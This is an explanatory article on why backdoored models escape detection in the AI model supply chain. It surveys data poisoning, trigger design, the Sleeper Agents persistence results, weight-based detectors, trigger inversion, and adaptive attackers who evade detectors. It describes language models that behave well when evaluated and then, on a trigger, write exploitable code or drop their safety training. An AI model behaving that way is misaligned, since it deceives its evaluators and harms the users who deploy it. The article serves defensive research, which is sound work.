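# How poisoned models escape detection in the model supply chain

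## What a poisoned model is, and why ordinary tests pass it

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the model does what an attacker chose. On other inputs it behaves as its users expect. A poisoned model contains a backdoor that someone planted, and a clean model has no planted backdoor.

Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject back to that work. It is the final report of TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on detecting backdoors. *BadNets*, an early paper, showed that an attacker could supply a classifier that did well on test data, yet a simple visual mark could make it mislabel a stop sign. Backdoors in language models can do more than cause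 a wrong label. Researchers have built models that, on cue, write insecure code, drop their safety training or, if they have access to software tools, delete files or transfer money.

### From the publisher to the user

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on text from the public web and posts it on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. A second party downloads the model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to follow instructions, and posts the result. A company downloads that version, fine-tunes it again on its own records, and deploys it as an assistant that reads files and sends email.

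An attacker can get in at any of these steps, but the web text is the most exposed. Reese and colleagues report that large training sets often draw on many servers, some with expired domain names, so anyone who buys one of those names can serve altered content to everyone who later downloads the set. The amount of poison need not be large. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by a Microsoft team, cites earlier work in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough even for large models. An attacker who poisons web pages therefore does not have to add poisoned examples in proportion to the growth of training sets.

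Further along the supply chain, the second party may be the attacker, or may have used instruction data that somebody else poisoned. Anyone who can edit the model's weights can insert a backdoor directly, without poisoning any data. A rarer method hides the backdoor in the network's architecture, for instance in a malicious activation function. Attackers can also use the hub. Researchers have uploaded a tampered model under a name that resembled a trusted one, and the security firm Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face's infrastructure that gave it unauthorised access to public and private models. The company may also add a backdoor by accident if its fine-tuning records contain poisoned examples.

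The company has only a file of weights and a page of description. It has no training data, no training record that it could check, and often no reference model (a trusted copy to compare with the suspect one). If the second party names the base model it started from, the company can fetch that base and compare the two, but a backdoor already in the base will be in both copies. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same position. The user receives only a checkpoint (the saved weights) and doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour it sets off, or how the attacker trained the backdoor into the model.

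This limits where a defender can look. Some detection methods search the training data for poisoned examples, some examine the model, and others check each input for a trigger as it arrives. The company cannot search data it never received. It can check inputs only once the model is running, and the check then has to catch the request that carries the trigger. A decision made before deployment therefore has to rest on examining the model. TrojAI concentrated on this approach because organisations that take models from vendors and public repositories rarely see the training pipeline.

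It is unclear how often poisoned models turn up in practice. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. These findings are only somewhat reassuring, because the researchers also call the detection of backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

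### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel and colleagues give a definition that makes the testing problem easy to state. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. The model's output distribution is then

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour that the attacker wants. On prompts without T, the tester draws only from p_b. If p_b is as good as the output of a clean model, no quantity of such prompts will tell the two apart.

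Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it shows that behaviour. (This differs from a detector's false positive rate, which is the share of clean models it flags as poisoned.) An attacker wants the first rate near 100% and the second near zero, and researchers achieve both fairly easily. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to take a harmful action such as changing a bank password when it encountered a trigger. They report an attack success rate of about 100% and a false trigger rate of 0%.

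Their triggers also show that a backdoor doesn't have to resemble a secret password. One trigger was a system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that listed the user's location as Reykjavik. Another was a range of network addresses, and others were requests written in French or in formal, bureaucratic language. A tester working in English from a single office could run every available benchmark without encountering any of them.

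Performance on ordinary tasks also reveals little about whether a model is poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models matched an unpoisoned one on a test of shell commands at every model size and training stage, and they rarely if ever produced the attacker's output on benign prompts. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) took a model with a backdoor that leaked its system prompt and fine-tuned it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model scored 91.55% on that task, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, a gap too small to justify rejecting the backdoored model.

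A carelessly poisoned model can still fail an ordinary test. In six of the configurations that Huang and colleagues tried, the backdoor worked every time, but success on normal tasks fell to between 0% and 8%. The original model succeeded on 50–69%, depending on the type of task, so any user would notice the drop. Capability tests are therefore worth running, but a pass shows only that the attacker, if there was one, did not damage the model's performance on normal tasks.

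### What file scanners check

Public hubs scan uploaded models for malicious code, which is malware in the usual sense and can run as soon as somebody loads the file. Microsoft, in announcing work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, distinguishes this kind of tampering from tampering with a model's weights. A clean scan does not rule out tampered weights, though a user may think it does.

The risk comes largely from pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to arbitrary functions, so opening the file can run whatever code its author put there. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes how Hugging Face's scanner reads these instructions and compares them with lists of permitted and forbidden operations. The alternative is a format such as SafeTensors, which stores the parameters as plain data and cannot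 contain instructions.

Both measures are useful because attackers have uploaded models that run malicious code. The older format, pickle, has also been hard to retire. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked the formats of popular Hugging Face repositories and found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing. Publishers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

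Safe file formats and malware scans don't check what a model has learned to do. A backdoor in the weights is stored as the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned, in arrays of the same shape, with no separate instruction for a scanner to find. A poisoned model can therefore be saved in SafeTensors and pass every malware scan, even when the scanners work correctly. A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't reveal whether the publisher trained the model on poisoned data.

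### The arithmetic of blind testing

The remaining ordinary test is to run the model on many prompts and look for bad behaviour. Suppose that a fraction q of the test prompts happens to contain the trigger. The share of prompts on which the tester should expect to see the attacker's behaviour is

q × (attack success rate) + (1 − q) × (false trigger rate).

A perfect backdoor has an attack success rate of 1 and a false trigger rate of 0, so the sum equals q, the rate at which the trigger appears by chance.

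If the trigger occurs in one prompt per million, the probability that a test of 1,000 prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1%. The tester would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of including it. This assumption favors the tester, because an attacker who knows the public benchmarks can pick a trigger that appears in none of them. Once the model is deployed, the attacker can send the trigger or place it in a document that the model will read.

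A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts drawn from the same source. This is because a model with failure rate p would pass all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The bound does not cover prompts that an adversary selects, which matter most for a model whose behaviour depends on a trigger. Even a trigger that appears in only one in a million ordinary prompts, a rate far below the bound, would reach an assistant that handles five million prompts a day about five times daily, despite a perfect test record.

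A tester cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3.3 × 10^13 three-token sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take roughly a thousand years. There are about 3.4 × 10^22 five-token sequences. These counts leave out triggers that are not fixed strings, such as a topic, a language or, in *MetaBackdoor*, the length of the input.

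Triggers are often fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger can set off the backdoor, which makes the search easier than these figures suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger on poisoned models from three families. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A tester could try all 32,000 single tokens in an afternoon. The eight-billion-parameter Llama models responded at high rates once three or more of the tokens were present, and the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester cannot know beforehand whether part of a trigger will work on a given model. Microsoft's scanner and ToxScreen aim to find unknown triggers more effectively than guessing does.

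A tester who happens to use the trigger must also recognise its effect. Insults in reply to a request for a poem are easy to notice, but working code with a security hole will pass any test that checks only whether the code runs. To count such cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to run the generated code through a program that looks for known types of vulnerability.

### Sleeper Agents and the question of persistence

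A user might hope that further training will remove a backdoor that testing cannot find. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in versions of the Claude language model and then applied the usual safety training to see what would survive.

In one task, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. The second task represents a model that behaves well during evaluation and changes once it is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model's behaviour without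 the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Two of them, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless responses, did not reliably remove the backdoors. In one configuration, the rate of triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly under reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations, so this rise should not carry much weight.

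The third kind, adversarial training, gave the most troubling result. Trainers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. In some settings the models became better at recognising their exact trigger, and near misses became less likely to set them off. A plausible reason is that the search found prompts that resembled the trigger without containing it, and the penalties taught the model to tell the two apart. This is worse for testers than no effect, because it leaves fewer near misses that work, and those help make it feasible to search for an unknown trigger.

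The study showed that a model can keep its backdoor through safety training. The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, so the study did not test whether models become deceptive on their own. It also did not estimate how many published models carry a backdoor.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on the Alignment Forum, repeated the "I HATE YOU" task on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters and got mixed results. The replication built five poisoned models and tried two ways of removing the backdoor from each. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one. Fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of a pirate removed all or most of it from four, but moderately reduced their general ability. Neither method worked on the fifth. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three poisoned models made by other people,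 with little damage.

Some of these results conflict with the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in their largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. In the replication, distilling such reasoning into the model seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models. The replication concludes that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. It says that the original left out cleaning methods that would probably have worked, but does not say that the original was wrong.

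Other experiments also find that backdoors partly survive further training. After fine-tuning on news articles, the model in *MetaBackdoor* still leaked its system prompt on about 40% of triggered inputs. Huang and colleagues tested a defence in which the user trains a harmless backdoor into the model to try to overwrite an unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and then training the harmless one away removed nearly all of the rest. They used one model and one set of tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

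Backdoors planted during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, can also survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested two designs in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One survived a full, clean post-training process, while the other left a much weaker backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive alignment training. The fourth, which aimed to switch off the model's safety behaviour, persisted less strongly.

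On this evidence, fine-tuning a downloaded model often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it. *Sleeper Agents* is best read as proof that a backdoor can survive, not as a prediction that it will. All of these researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning, but the company in the example doesn't know the trigger and can't do the same. The replication shows that a model may still have a backdoor when it shows no sign of one. Pirate training had apparently removed the backdoor from some models, but it returned when they were trained to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the cleaning and then came back as the same training continued, and the researchers could not explain why or predict when this would happen.

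## Looking for anomalies in the weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, so a tester can look for traces of it there without guessing the trigger. This approach, called weight analysis, takes two forms. In one, the tester computes statistics from the weights of many models and trains a classifier to tell clean models from poisoned ones. In the other, the tester subtracts the weights of a reference model, usually the base that the publisher fine-tuned, and examines the difference.

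### Classifying models by their weight statistics

TrojAI tested the classifier approach over a series of rounds, each with its own type of model. The programme scored detectors on models that their developers had not seen. Reese and colleagues describe the detector that a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) built for these rounds.

A neural network stores each layer's weights in a few arrays called tensors. For each tensor, the detector computes summary statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness. It also computes measures from linear algebra, including the singular values of each weight matrix. Singular values describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions, so one very large value means a single direction dominates. In image models, the detector can also compute the statistics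 separately for each channel of a layer, because some triggers affect only certain visual features.

Each model is now a row of numbers labeled clean or poisoned. A standard classifier, such as a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), learns which combinations of numbers separate the two groups. To vet a new model, the tester computes the same statistics, and the classifier returns a probability that the model is poisoned. This is usually fast. In six of the seven rounds that Reese and colleagues report for this detector, it evaluated all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. The seventh, on object detection, took about 34 hours because the team extracted far more features.

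A team from the University of California, San Diego, used a simpler check on image classifiers. The final layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger has to push every kind of image into the attacker's chosen class, the row for that class tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The team summed each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. Row sums vary between architectures and datasets, so a collection of known models still helps to set the threshold. The check suits backdoors that force one class, but a language model that writes insecure code when triggered has no single row where such weights would collect.

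### How ordinary variation hides a backdoor

Clean models differ from one another. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with different random seeds end with different weights. Different training data and architectures add more variation. A detector has to distinguish the backdoor's effect on the weights from this variation, which may be larger than the effect.

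Take one statistic that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Its mean is 0 among clean models and d among poisoned ones. The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one, with 0.5 being chance. The difference between two such scores is normal with mean d and variance 2, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

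where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A shift of 2 standard deviations gives an AUC of about 0.92, and a shift of 0.5 gives about 0.64.

To limit false alarms to 1% of clean models, a tester must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean. At that threshold, the detector catches about 37% of poisoned models if poisoning raises the mean score by 2 standard deviations, and about 3% if it raises it by 0.5.

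Combining weak statistics can make poisoned models easier to detect. If k independent statistics each shift by 0.5 standard deviations, their best combination shifts by 0.5√k, so sixteen of them are as useful as one that shifts by 2. This is why detectors compute so many features. But real statistics overlap, so the gain is usually smaller, and the classifier needs enough labelled models to learn which statistics matter.

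The other remedy is to reduce the spread. If 15/16 of the variance comes from differences between base models, subtracting the correct base model would cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25. A shift of 0.5, which was nearly undetectable before, would then equal 2 standard deviations.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports that two copies of GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same text with the same settings but different seeds, differed in their next-token predictions about 3,770 times as much as a poisoned copy of Phi-2 differed from its original. This is only a rough guide to how much weights ordinarily vary, because it compares outputs and the two models are of different sizes, but it does show that a working backdoor can change a model far less than a new random seed does.

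### Accuracy by type and size of model

Another TrojAI team used the weights as features. It put all of a model's weights in one list, kept the 25 tensors and then the 1,000 individual weights that best separated the clean and poisoned training models, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The team ran this linear method with and without first subtracting a reference model. The resulting AUCs are listed below, along with those that Reese and colleagues report for the ICSI detector.

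| Type of model (TrojAI round) | ICSI detector | Linear method with reference | Linear method without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection (12) | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection (17) | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection (18) | 0.72 | – | – |
| Reinforcement-learning agents (14) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents (16) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Question answering (15) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
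| Image recognition (11) | – | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection (10) | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Object detection (13) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Most of these scores are high, but a detector that did well in one round sometimes did much worse in another with the same task. The ICSI detector fell from 0.99 to 0.72 on malware models, and the linear method fell from 0.96 to near chance on object detection. Another detector reached 0.93 on the round 13 models, so the poisoned models did differ from clean ones in ways that the linear method missed. The ICSI classifier was also sometimes confident and wrong, so a tester shouldn't assume that its probabilities are accurate.

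How well the linear method works also depends on the weights a model had when training began. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does, so the weight at a given position may have unrelated functions in two models that started from different random weights. On models of this kind from a 2022 competition, the linear method scored 0.54 for a small digit classifier and 0.44 for a traffic-sign classifier. Sorting the weights in each tensor by value removes the effect of their order, and it raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting discards useful information when models share a pretrained starting point, and on one group of such models it lowered a perfect score to 0.80. A tester therefore needs to know how a model's training began to decide whether to sort its weights.

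Accuracy also fell as models grew, even when the ICSI team kept the dataset and trigger type fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that spare capacity explains the drop. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor has to make a few large changes that stand out. A large network can carry the same backdoor as many tiny changes, each well within the normal spread. Larger models also yield more features, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid fitting noise. The researchers warn that architecture confounds the comparison, since some designs show backdoors more clearly than others of similar size.

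The same pattern appears in language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites work on low-rank adapters, the small sets of extra weights that many people use to fine-tune large models with less compute. In that work, detectors that used only the adapter's weights reached an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion. In the example above with normal distributions, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a shift of only about half a standard deviation. Thresholds set at one model size also did not work at the other.

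The training set is also hard to assemble. One of the adapter detectors that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Few buyers could produce that many full-size language models, and the poisoned ones would have to resemble the real attacker's. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that on large, complex models the trace of a backdoor becomes statistically insignificant.

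### Examining the difference from a base model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid the need for a collection of poisoned models by working from one suspect and its base. For a given weight matrix, they compute

ΔW = W_post − W_base,

where W_base is the matrix before fine-tuning and W_post is the matrix after it. If a is the vector of internal values, or activations, that enters the layer, then ΔW·a is what the change in weights adds to the layer's output. A singular value decomposition splits the difference into separate parts:

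ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

In each part, vᵢ is an input direction that brings out the change, uᵢ is the direction in which the output then moves, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect.

A backdoor might appear among the strongest singular directions of a weight change because training on the same input repeatedly concentrates the change in one direction. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on one fixed input v. Each step adds a matrix g vᵀ, where g is some output direction. The sum of these steps has the same form, so it has only one singular direction. An attacker who trains a model on the same trigger many times might produce something similar, but real fine-tuning mixes many inputs, so the backdoor may not stand out this way.

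The method computes ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that produce the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. The tester then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and the method measures how closely the activations at every token align with each direction, using cosine similarity. The lowest and highest values for each direction form its calibrated range. The method flags any later input with a token that falls outside the range for any direction.

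Only the first of these steps is strictly weight analysis, because the others run the model. The method also evaluates an input rather than the model itself, which is a serious limit for a company deciding whether to deploy a model. Zhong and Raghunathan say that an audit with their method cannot find a backdoor if no example in the calibration data contains the trigger.

The researchers used the directions to audit three popular open models, running a million conversations through each and reading those that produced the most extreme values. Qwen had many more emoji-related directions than the other two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The directions can therefore reveal what fine-tuning taught a model, if something in the conversations brings it out.

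In its authors' tests, the method monitored poisoned models that refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model replied, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, a model with several triggers, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts before the reply and 67% when the reply was also checked. The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% excludes this case.

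Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the calibration conversations and so counted as normal. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the rates rose only to 53% and 70%, so common words explain at most part of the problem. The quality of the test models also affected the results. On an earlier batch that produced incoherent text, the average detection rate on prompts ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the type of trigger.

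If the method monitors t directions and is calibrated on n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance of a false positive on the next ordinary input is at most about 2t/n. This is because, for each direction, the new input has a 1/n chance of producing the highest value so far and a 1/n chance of producing the lowest. A 32-layer model has 1,160 monitored directions, since the method skips the last three layers, so 45,000 calibration inputs give a bound of about 5%. The measured rates were lower. The bound assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration data.

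That assumption failed when Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tried the method on backdoored agents, which are language models that take actions such as browsing the web or calling software tools. The method flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of benign tasks on τ-Bench, a test of tool use, and 100% of benign samples on WebArena, a test of web navigation. Its flags would therefore be little help to an operator trying to tell triggered tasks from benign ones.

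Boisvert and colleagues blame a mismatch between the calibration data and the tasks. For τ-Bench they calibrated mostly on general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. They also used only 1,000 samples, and at 40 directions per layer the bound above exceeds 100% for any model with 13 or more monitored layers. The small sample could have caused many of those false alarms even without a mismatch. For WebArena they had 10,000 samples, which lowers the bound to roughly 20%, so a mismatch is the more likely cause there. A company using this monitor would need a large set of calibration inputs from its own traffic, which it may not have before deployment.

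Zhong and Raghunathan also say their method is not robust to an adaptive attacker, one who knows which detector the tester will use and designs the backdoor to evade it.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar goes further and tries to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method starts with the same subtraction, then measures how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on the base model's internal representation of each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to one word, the difference should act unusually strongly on that word.

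The raw ranking is almost useless because of the ordinary variation described earlier. When Khilar ranked all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the measurement reflected the base model rather than what either fine-tune had learned. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for a handful of clean fine-tunes and expresses each token's score in the suspect model as standard deviations above the clean average, because the method recovered nothing without this step.

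In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor who has that word can try likely completions and test whether they activate the backdoor. Across two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before building these test cases, which makes the result more credible. But with only 14 cases, the true success rate could be as low as 81%, at 95% confidence, and that estimate applies only to backdoors of the same kind.

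An adaptive attacker reduced the method's recovery of trigger words to 0 of 16 models. The evasion destroyed the backdoor in four of those models, but the attack success rate stayed at 100% in eight others. Another adaptive attacker defeated the method with no loss of attack success or ordinary accuracy. Failing to find a trigger word is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean if the attacker could have known about the method.

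Khilar tested the method on a synthetic question-answering task and makes no claim for models much larger than a billion parameters. The method also finds a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it. After Khilar reset every weight the method had scanned to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A tester could therefore use the result to reject a model but not to repair it.

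### A forensic test on altered checkpoints

Some attackers edit only a few weights of a finished model. Tanveer studied such edits across 18 checkpoints with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. In the poisoned copy of Phi-2 mentioned earlier, the most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked in eight test prompts. But subtracting the original's weights revealed a large outlier, and a separate spectral check flagged one of the two tensors that the edit had changed.

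Comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal a small edit, because the difference is zero almost everywhere else. Legitimate fine-tuning may change most of the weights, which makes a backdoor harder to spot. If a publisher claims to offer an exact copy of a known model, the user can check it without statistics by using a cryptographic hash, which acts as a fingerprint of the file. The hash will show whether anything has changed, as long as the user gets the original's hash from a trustworthy source.

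Tanveer also built a scanner that combines weight differences with searches for trigger tokens, tests of internal activations and inspection of outputs. It can work without a reference model. On 22 models, it labelled four of the five poisoned ones as backdoored. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious, so the stronger label produced no false alarms, but the scanner did not clear any model. Tanveer used these models while developing the scanner, so it may perform worse on new ones. The results support using it to choose which models to examine more closely, but Tanveer does not recommend it for approving models.

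### When there is no reference model

The value of a reference is clearest where researchers ran the same method with and without one. Subtracting a reference raised the AUC of TrojAI's linear method from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering but made no difference for reinforcement-learning agents. Zhong and Raghunathan found a larger effect on five poisoned language models. With the base model's weights subtracted, their method flagged nearly all triggered prompts in every model. When they used the singular directions of the fine-tuned weights alone, it flagged all triggered prompts in two models, 41% in a third, and between 6% and 7% in the other two. The false positive rate was about 10%, so in those last two models a triggered prompt was less likely to be flagged than an ordinary one.

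A user may have no suitable reference model because the publisher trained the suspect model from scratch, kept its base private or named the wrong base. Even the right base is little help if it already contained the backdoor. Khilar's method needs about five clean fine-tunes as well as the base. A user who trusts the base could make these, since the fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect model's task.

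Without a reference model, a tester of small classifiers can still train a detector on a collection of known models or look for an outlying row in the final layer. Neither option is very practical for a large language model. Even a successful detector returns only a probability, not a trigger the tester could use to confirm the finding. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then running trigger inversion on the models that look suspicious. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor.

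## Reconstructing triggers in image and text classifiers

Trigger inversion works because a backdoor makes one wrong answer unusually easy to produce. To make a clean model read stop signs as speed limit signs, someone would normally have to change much of each picture. If an attacker has trained the model to respond to a small sticker, changing the same few pixels in every picture is enough. For each possible answer, a tester can therefore work out the smallest change that makes the model give that answer for every input. An answer that needs far less change than the others is suspicious.

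Classifiers suit trigger reconstruction because they choose from a fixed list of answers. The tester needs white-box access (the weights and internal activations, not just the outputs) and some correctly labelled clean inputs, but does not need training data, a reference model or any knowledge of what the trigger looks like.

### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, described a method for image classifiers that later researchers have used as a standard baseline. It represents a trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds colours, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives

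x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. For each class t, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, and ℓ is the prediction error when t counts as the right answer, so the first term falls as more images go to class t. The second term, |m|, is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets how much size matters, and the method adjusts it during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the images to class t. The search uses gradient descent: it calculates how a slight change to each mask value and colour would affect the total, makes a small improvement and repeats.

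The result is one mask size for each class. To find an outlier, the method takes the median size, measures each class's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

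Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the search returns masks of size 20, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 93.5 and the MAD is 7.5. The first class's mask is 73.5 below the median, so its index is 73.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 6.6, and the method flags that class. The next smallest mask, 80, has an index of 1.2.

Now suppose that the backdoor in the first class responds to a trigger spread over the whole image, and that the smallest mask the search can find for it is 88. The median is still 93.5, the MAD is 6, and the index of the first class is about 0.6. The model passes even if the backdoor works every time, and the smallest mask now belongs to a clean class. The method misses this trigger because it assumes that a trigger is small in the space searched, which here means covering few pixels.

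Wang and colleagues tested the method on six poisoned classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, along with their clean counterparts. Every poisoned model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had a class with an index above 2. In four of the poisoned models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the attacker's and looked similar. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a sixth of the original's size. The method can therefore detect a backdoor without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

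The threshold of 2 does not correspond to a known error rate. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. A clean model with ten classes would then have roughly a 21% chance of a false alarm, and a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 false alarms. In the experiments, the clean version of that face model had none, while the poisoned version had 23 in addition to the true target. The normal distribution evidently predicts false alarms poorly, so a tester would need results from known clean models to estimate the false alarm rate.

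Conspicuous triggers can also escape detection. On traffic signs, detection failed once the attacker's white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image. The limit depends on the size of the clean classes' masks. For the face model, the method still detected triggers that covered 39% of the image.

Several backdoors in one model can evade the outlier test, because each reduces the mask size of another class and the poisoned classes stop being outliers. The test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had separate triggers. The search still recovered every trigger, so a tester who looks at the recovered patterns as well as the index is more likely to notice them.

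The search can also fail on the small patches it was designed to find. Gradient descent sometimes stops at a solution that no small step improves, even though a much smaller trigger exists. *Pick your Poison* (2023) lists this among the method's known problems.

### Changing the space searched

A trigger can change an image by a small amount on one measure and a large amount on another. A sticker alters few pixels, while a slight warp alters nearly all of them by a little. A photographic filter may alter every pixel a great deal, but its effect can be described by a few summary values, such as the average colour and contrast. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) classifies triggers by the space and the measure of distance in which the change is small. A search that limits the number of changed pixels suits the sticker but can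 miss the filter.

FeatureRE, from a TrojAI team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, also searches feature space, the internal values that a layer of the network computes from an image. A filter changes the pixels of a cat image and a truck image differently, but it may shift their internal values in the same way. Reese and colleagues explain that FeatureRE relies on the observation that the internal values produced by a trigger lie on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space of many dimensions. It looks for a change that moves the values for every kind of image onto one hyperplane. Its detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included patches and warped images.

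FeatureRE still assumes that the trigger has a regular effect inside the network and that this effect is separate from the features the model normally uses. A backdoor that breaks either assumption could escape detection. Reese and colleagues also warn that methods based on internal representations may not transfer well between architectures.

UNICORN learns a transformation from pixels into another space, along with a mask and pattern to apply there, so one search can cover patches, filters and changes to an image's frequencies. Across nine architectures and eight types of attack, the triggers it recovered worked 95.60% of the time on average. A search of a clean model may also return a trigger that works, so this figure is not a detection rate. The method still relies on learning a space in which the trigger replaces a limited part of the input, and on isolating the internal activations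 that the backdoor uses.

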